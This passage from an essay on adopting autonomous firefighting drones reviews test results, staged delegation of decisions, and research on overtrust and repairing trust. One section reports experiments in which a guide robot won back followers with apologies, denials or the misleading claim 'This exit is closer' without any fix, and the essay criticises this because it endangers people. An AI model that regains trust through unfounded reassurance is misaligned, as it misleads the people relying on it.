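| **Rain and Sikorsky** | Helps pilots put out wildfires more safely and accurately (Lockheed Martin) | Designed to support early suppression (San Bernardino County Fire) | Three out of three drops put out a small gas flame in 2024 (Lockheed Martin); 24 flight hours in 2025, with no count of hits |
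| **Windracers in Lancashire** | In simulations, 20–30 aircraft could cover an area the size of California (Magil) | The drones found and approached several small, controlled fires (Lancashire Fire and Rescue Service) | No detection rate; the BBC saw drones find a fire in a bin and simulate putting it out (The London Weekly) |

The three successful drops are the only result in the table that gives both attempts and successes. The target was a 12-inch ring of burning gas, which doesn't spread or throw embers, and the crosswind was 8 to 10 knots. By the earlier formula, three successes in three attempts rule out only failure rates above about 63%.

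The California tests in 2025 were harder because firefighters lit piles of brush for the helicopter to find and gusts reached 30 knots. During one series of drops, a crewed command helicopter flew alongside it. This begins to address Coulson's objection to sharing the air with an autonomous helicopter, although these crews had planned the flight together.

None of this would justify letting one of these systems act alone at a real fire. The published evidence supports having the Windracers swarm report fires and having the other two make further drops at planned burns, after approval. Joe Stutler, who spent decades commanding wildfire responses and has no connection with Aspen or Seneca, told Zander that he would try the drones but had seen no results. The companies may have much better data than they have published, and a fire service considering a purchase should ask for it.

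Aspen's plans have become more cautious. In February, the department hoped to use the drones that summer, but by November it expected to start in 2027 at the earliest. Private donors are covering the cost, about $2.5 million over five years, partly because the technology is unproven, Aspen Public Radio reports. Donors also support the Cal Fire unit that tested Seneca's drones in July. DroneXL argues that donor funding removes the usual career risk of a failed trial. It should also make it easier for a chief to reduce a drone's autonomy, because nobody has to defend spending the fire engine budget on it.

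### Experiments on gradual delegation

No known experiment compares gradual with immediate delegation among firefighters. There is little research of any kind on people and machines working together at wildfires. *Hierarchical Framework for Optimizing Wildfire Surveillance and Suppression using Human-Autonomous Teaming* (2024) finds surprisingly few studies of such mixed teams, because most researchers have concentrated on fully autonomous ones.

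The closest experiment tested the order in which people get control. In *Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams* (2019), participants twice supervised robots in a simulated emergency. In one session they agreed to a robot assistant's proposed actions, and in the other they chose which robots to send and where. People who began by agreeing to the robot's proposals tended to trust it more overall.

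This seems to favour starting with a drone that proposes options over starting with one that only follows orders. But the participants were not experts, and the researchers suggest the robot had shown them which actions lead to success. An experienced commander already knows this and may find the proposals more irritating than reassuring. The results were preliminary, and the questionnaire measured how much people trusted the robot, not whether that trust was justified. In both sessions a person approved or chose every action, so the experiment can't show how people respond when a robot starts to act alone.

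Robinson (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, examines 16 search-and-rescue missions, some carried out by human operators working with robots and some by robots alone. Operators said they managed the robots closely at first and came to trust them over time. In one case, operators took manual control and caused robots to roll over, damaging them. Approval and take-over can therefore cause errors as well as prevent them, and a service should count both.

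The operators' change of attitude is encouraging for gradual delegation, but there was no comparison group that received full autonomy on the first day. One operator also said that the robots had improved a great deal in the previous six to 12 months, so the operators may have come to trust them because they got used to them, because the robots got better, or both. One operator suggested that newcomers start by watching the robots work on their own, which a fire service could easily arrange during the reporting stage.

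The main reason to hand over decisions in stages is to limit the harm from mistakes. Even if this did nothing for the crew's trust, it would let the fire service find the drone's errors while a person could still stop them.

### The objection from delay

Some fires grow too quickly for a careful sequence of approvals. Rain's chief executive, Maxwell Brodie, told ASCE that response times of 20 or 30 minutes have to fall below ten, and often to five or six minutes after a fire starts. Remote fires take much longer to reach, and Andersen said one on a ridge near Aspen might take an hour or two. If a service spends years moving its drone from one stage to the next, the drone could miss chances to save houses during that time.

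Moving through the stages can also be very slow. A district with 20 suitable fires a year would need more than seven years to collect 149 clean runs from real incidents, and the supplier would have changed the software many times by then. A service that insisted on collecting every run from real incidents would never get beyond the approval stage.

But most of the delay at a remote fire comes before anyone has to approve a drop. Someone has to detect the fire, and the drone has to take off and fly there. Seneca's drones average 30 miles an hour, so even if they took off at once, they could attack within ten minutes only at fires less than five miles away. Provided the airspace is clear, a fire service can let drones launch and fly by themselves long before it lets them choose where to drop water.

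The drone officer can also approve drops while the drone is in flight. In the ridge case, he has five minutes to ask the caller about people nearby, look at the map and approve up to three drops inside a marked circle. The drone can then start work when it arrives, as long as it detects nobody there. Approving drops before seeing the site is a real weakness, but the officer can watch the pictures as they come in and withdraw the approval.

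Handing over decisions faster wouldn't currently save much time in Aspen. Zander reports that the waiver US aviation regulators granted in October 2026 lets the drones fly up to 200 feet but not over populated areas, and requires someone to keep them in sight at all times. Before a drone can cross a ridge, a firefighter has to be on top of the ridge or on the far side. This rule is hardest to meet at fires that take crews an hour or two to reach, which is where the drones could help most.

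The objection is strongest for a small fire far from people, when a drone is overhead and the drone officer can't answer. A service should test that case first, using planned burns and results from other services with the same drone, instead of waiting until the drone has done well at easier jobs near the station. It should also set a date for each review, so that the drone doesn't stay at one stage because nobody has checked its record.

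The record has to include the harm done by waiting for approval, so the service can log how long the drone waited each time and how much the fire grew meanwhile. If drone officers keep approving good drops two minutes late, the service should either find a quicker way to approve them or consider whether these drops still need approval.

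## Detecting too much trust and recovering after a failure

Crews may stop doing their own searches when a drone has a good record. In *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, one Swiss firefighter imagined colleagues saying "the drone went looking and it didn't find anything. It's fine", and thought they might have to make themselves look again. Another thought the drone's only possible disadvantage was that people might rely on it too much or misread its information.

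Over-reliance is hard to notice because it usually does no visible harm. In the earlier example of a drone that detects 60% of victims in smoke, about 15% of its "nobody found" reports were wrong. A crew that stopped searching after every such report would still have about a 45% chance of leaving nobody behind in five fires. After five fires without a missed victim, the crew might well regard skipping the search as normal.

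### Following a robot that had just got lost

In the best-known experiment on this kind of trust, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues asked volunteers, mostly students, to follow a robot to a meeting room, but did not mention an emergency. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher operated it. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* reports that 13 people saw it go straight to the room and 13 saw it take a roundabout route. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how it went into the wrong room and circled twice.

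The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that two more people stayed in the room, so the result may not have been quite unanimous.

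In smaller follow-up tests, some people followed the robot even after a researcher had told them it was broken. When it pointed six people towards a dark room with no visible exit, most did not leave the way they had come in. The robot's mistakes during the emergency itself were the only thing the researchers found that persuaded people not to follow it.

An earlier online version gave a very different result. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had a robot guide people to a meeting room in a simulated office, then gave them 30 seconds to get out when an alarm sounded. Of those the robot had led there efficiently, 71% followed it during the evacuation, compared with only 24% of those it had led by a roundabout route. The real smoke and real robot in the physical experiment may explain the different result, or the exit sign may. The sign was clearly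 visible on screen, but Wagner notes that few people noticed it in the physical experiment.

A later study, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), gives some support to the physical result. Researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, and about 95% of them followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit.

A fire service should therefore assume that most members of the public will follow its drone's directions, even if they are wrong. People may not expect this of themselves, since bystanders in the Swiss trials said they couldn't fully rely on a drone that simply told them where to go.

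The experiment is much weaker evidence about trained crews. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the researchers' own doubts: participants may have guessed that they were safe, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the study. Wagner adds that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. They were also trying to leave a building, with no commander or plan, whereas firefighters go in to find someone else and are used to doubting reports.

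Training might not be enough. Five of the seven people with drone experience in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study accepted a false report of a person. Unlike the students in the study, firefighters also have a reason to believe a report that nobody was found, because it spares them a dangerous search. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with fire crews, so a fire service has to test its own.

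### Measuring what crews do

Observing what crews do with the drone's reports is a more informative measure of trust than questionnaires or physical signals such as heart rate. Asking crews how much they trust the drone is easy but can mislead. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people playing a game trusted a robot more when it had a modern synthetic voice than when it had the default robot voice, but their questionnaire answers indicated the opposite. Heart rate is hard to interpret because a firefighter's heart beats faster at a fire for many reasons.

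Suppose a drone makes 100 reports, of which 80 are correct. Crew A accepts all 80 correct reports and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 95. The table compares Crew A with two other invented crews.

| | Reports accepted | Correct reports accepted | Wrong reports accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crew A** | 95 of 100 | 80 of 80 (100%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| **Crew B** | 80 of 100 | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
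| **Crew C** | 80 of 100 | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

Crew A catches only a quarter of the drone's mistakes, but a chief who knew only that it accepts 95% of reports might conclude that the crew had learned to work with a good drone. The crew's overall accuracy also makes the problem hard to see, because correct reports greatly outnumber wrong ones. Crew A makes the right choice 85 times in 100, slightly better than the 80 it would get by accepting every report.

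Crew B is even easier to misjudge. It accepts correct and wrong reports equally often, so it would do just as well by accepting 80% of reports at random. Its trust looks calibrated because it accepts 80% of reports from a drone that is right 80% of the time. Crew C has the same acceptance rate but can usually tell correct reports from wrong ones.

Before blaming crew B, the service should find out what information the crew had. A crew that receives only the words "nobody found" cannot tell a good report from a bad one, so better reports may help it more than a warning about complacency.

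Twenty wrong reports are not many to judge a crew by. If crew A accepted 15 of them, its true rate of accepting wrong reports could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. A more accurate drone makes this rate harder to estimate, because one that is right 98% of the time gives only two wrong reports in 100. Instructors can get more cases by planting wrong reports in exercises.

At real fires, crews tend to discover mistakes only in the reports they check, so the reports they accept without checking can look perfect. To find these mistakes, the service can pick some of the accepted hotspot reports at random and send someone to check them once the fire is under control. Victims can't wait that long, so the service has to measure missed searches in training.

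An instructor could test the Swiss firefighter's worry by hiding a dummy in a room, having the drone report "nobody found", and seeing whether the crew goes in. If they do, the instructor should also record how long they stay and whether they look behind the furniture, because a crew may walk through a room without searching it properly.

When a crew checks the drone's reports matters more than how often. A crew that sends someone to verify three in ten reports, whether the air is clear or thick with smoke, shows the poor resolution that Lee and See describe. Checking every report in both conditions is safer, but the crew then gains little from the drone in clear air.

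Take-over times can reveal a gradual loss of attention. If a drone officer needed six seconds to notice a frozen picture in March and 20 in September, he is probably watching less closely. The service should also count unnecessary take-overs, or it may reward an officer who takes control whenever the picture flickers.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) describes a driving-simulator study in which 40 people could watch videos while the car drove itself. The researchers asked about trust eight times in each drive and recorded take-overs and how much people monitored the car. In heavy rain, with slight swerves and money apparently at stake, the drivers trusted the car less, took over more and monitored it more. A fire service would want to see the same pattern in its drone crews as smoke thickens. If a crew reports less trust but doesn't check the drone more, it may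 lack the time or the people to do so.

### Whether one failure loses the cause

A participant in Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues' UK and Spanish focus groups expected trust to fall far too low after a failure, saying, "The first time it fails that's it, you've lost the cause". The online evacuation supports that view, since a single bad trip cut the share of people who followed the robot from 71% to 24%. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people were also less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

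In several recent experiments, though, trust came back. When Ebinger and colleagues made the car swerve into the next lane for about 20 seconds, drivers' trust fell at once but recovered fully as the car went on driving normally. A review of 69 studies, cited in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), found that performance was the strongest predictor of trust in robots.

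Trying to repair trust with words helps much less. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert's analysis of 22 experiments with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but on average, trying to repair trust was so little better than not trying that Esterwood called the benefit "not practically meaningful".

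Some effects are larger than the average. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched building materials and counted bricks. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This restored 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. People's opinion of how the robot communicated recovered more than their opinion of its competence, which is reasonable, because an apology doesn't show that the robot has become more competent.

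*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a firefighting game with 38 players, who were not required to be firefighters. Halfway through, the robot refused to help with a fire because it was helping someone leave the building. Half the players saw only "I'm busy", while the other half learned the reason. Trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed as follows.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
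|---|---|---|---|
| **"I'm busy"** | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| **Explanation** | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly softened the first reaction, but trust then recovered almost to its earlier level. A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, showed less benefit. Trust fell by 5.79 points among players who got the explanation and by 6.35 among those who didn't. The robot had also done nothing wrong, so an explanation like this would suit a drone that leaves a hotspot to follow a casualty, but it can't make up for a drone missing a casualty.

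An explanation may repair trust more fully after a mistake than after a deliberate choice. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining an error repaired every aspect of trust it measured, while explaining a deliberate choice restored confidence in the partner's ability but not in its good intentions or integrity. A crew might regain trust sooner in a drone that failed to detect a firefighter than in one whose software gave a burning shed priority over him.

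Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In an earlier experiment by Esterwood and Robert, described by the World Economic Forum (2023), no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully repaired trust after three mistakes. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that people lose more trust in a robot when it breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler attempt at repair. Compensating people for the harm may work better. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), this was the most effective response from a robot that repeatedly let people down.

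A fire service shouldn't necessarily try to overcome this resistance. Three failures are evidence about the drone's reliability, so a crew that no longer listens to apologies may have judged the drone correctly.

So the focus-group participant was probably too pessimistic about one ordinary failure, as long as the drone works well afterward. But nobody died in these experiments, and players in the firefighting game had to use the robot for some fires. A crew that has lost someone because of a drone can refuse to use it again, and these experiments don't show how to regain that crew's trust.

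### Reassurance without a fix

In the online evacuation, Robinette and colleagues also tested whether the robot could regain people's trust by speaking to them. An apology or promise straight after the roundabout trip made little difference. When the robot gave the same apology or promise during the emergency, about the same share of people followed it as followed the efficient robot. The message "This exit is closer" had a similar effect, although the exit was about as far away as the marked one and the participants didn't check.

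Nobody had improved the robot's navigation. It got its followers back by giving people a reason to trust it when they had no time to examine that reason. (The researchers left out the 29% of people who failed a check on what the message had said, so the effect would be weaker at a noisy fire where many people miss it.)

Other experiments also suggest that people judge more than a robot's reliability. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations, even uninformative ones, made people more likely to follow a robot away from the crowd. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*, the robot could restore trust by denying that it had made a mistake. Denial doesn't always work, and *WSM-Aware HRI* cites experiments where it did worse than saying nothing. But it should never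 work if people are judging only the robot's reliability.

Persuading crews to trust a drone more without improving it can leave more people behind in buildings. Suppose a drone makes 100 "nobody found" reports in smoke, and 15 are wrong. After a well-publicised failure, crews search after 90 of the reports, chosen without knowing which are wrong, and find everyone in the buildings they search. On average, they leave one or two people behind. If a chief's persuasive talk then leads crews to search after only 50 reports, they leave seven or eight behind, although the drone's accuracy has not changed.

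Good performance can also restore trust that isn't deserved. In a study by Ebinger and colleagues, drivers monitored the car more when it began to swerve and relaxed as soon as the swerving stopped, but in every failure drive the car swerved again about five kilometres after the first swerve. Likewise, 20 successful flights in clear air are no reason to trust a drone in thick smoke if it has already missed someone there.

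### After a missed casualty

Suppose a drone searches a smoke-filled flat and reports "nobody found", but the crew searches anyway and finds a woman alive behind the sofa. The service should suspend the drone's use for searches, keep the logs, tell crews what happened, retest the drone and then restore its authority in steps.

At the fire, the commander stops using the drone to look for people and treats every room it has reported on that night as unsearched, because whatever hid the woman from the drone may have hidden someone else. By the next morning, the service should suspend indoor searches in smoke for every drone with the same software. Mapping can continue if the fault can't affect it. A dirty lens could affect both mapping and searching, so someone should inspect the camera before the next flight.

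Someone should copy the logs and the original video before anybody restarts the drone, updates it or returns it to the supplier, since any of these could erase evidence. Participants in the focus groups wanted robots' data stored with timestamps for this kind of internal investigation. The drone officer and the commander should write down what they remember before they watch the video. Once they know where the woman was, a faint patch beside the sofa may look obvious, which makes it hard to judge fairly whether the officer should have spotted it.

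The service should tell crews about the failure within a day, before rumours start. The first message can be short: "The drone missed a woman behind a sofa in thick smoke. We don't know why yet. Until we do, search every room yourselves." It shouldn't promise that this will never happen again, because the service can't know that and breaking the promise would damage trust.

A second message should explain the cause once the service knows it. For example, the camera may have picked up the woman's arm, but the software discarded it as too small to be a person. Crews would then know that the drone may also miss other people who are partly hidden, but that they have little new reason to doubt its hotspot maps. Unlike general reassurance, this explanation should lower their trust only in situations where the drone could fail in the same way.

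The retest should begin by reproducing the failure with the old software. If the old version now finds a dummy behind the sofa, the test doesn't match what happened at the fire, and a pass by the new version would prove little. The testers then need to try new hiding places, in case the supplier has only trained the software to recognise that sofa. They also need to repeat some of the old hiding places, in case the update has made the software worse at another task.

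Suppose the old software found 60% of partly hidden dummies and the supplier expects the new version to find 90%. If the new version finds ten out of ten, it has very probably improved, because the old one would do that in only about one of every 165 ten-dummy tests. But ten trials are too few to show that it has reached 90%.

If the drone passes, it can return to reporting what it detects while crews search every room as before. It regains further authority only by meeting the same standards as the first time, and the same triggers for reducing that authority apply. Before the first few searches, the drone officer should remind the commander of the failure and give her the retest result. The online evacuation suggests that people pay most attention to such information when they are about to decide, and here the information would be true.

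The service should keep measuring the crews as well as the drone. Crews may start skipping searches again within weeks, or may still refuse to look at hotspot maps that were never at fault. Some people will probably take longer than others to regain trust. Among Webb and colleagues' players, negative attitudes to robots were not linked to trust before the refusal, but players with more negative attitudes reported less trust after the game. Letting a wary firefighter hide the dummies for the next retest would give him better evidence than another talk.

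If nobody can find the cause, the drone shouldn't resume the task just because months have passed without another miss, since it wasn't searching for anyone during the suspension. Crews can search smoke-filled rooms themselves and keep using the drone to find hotspots.
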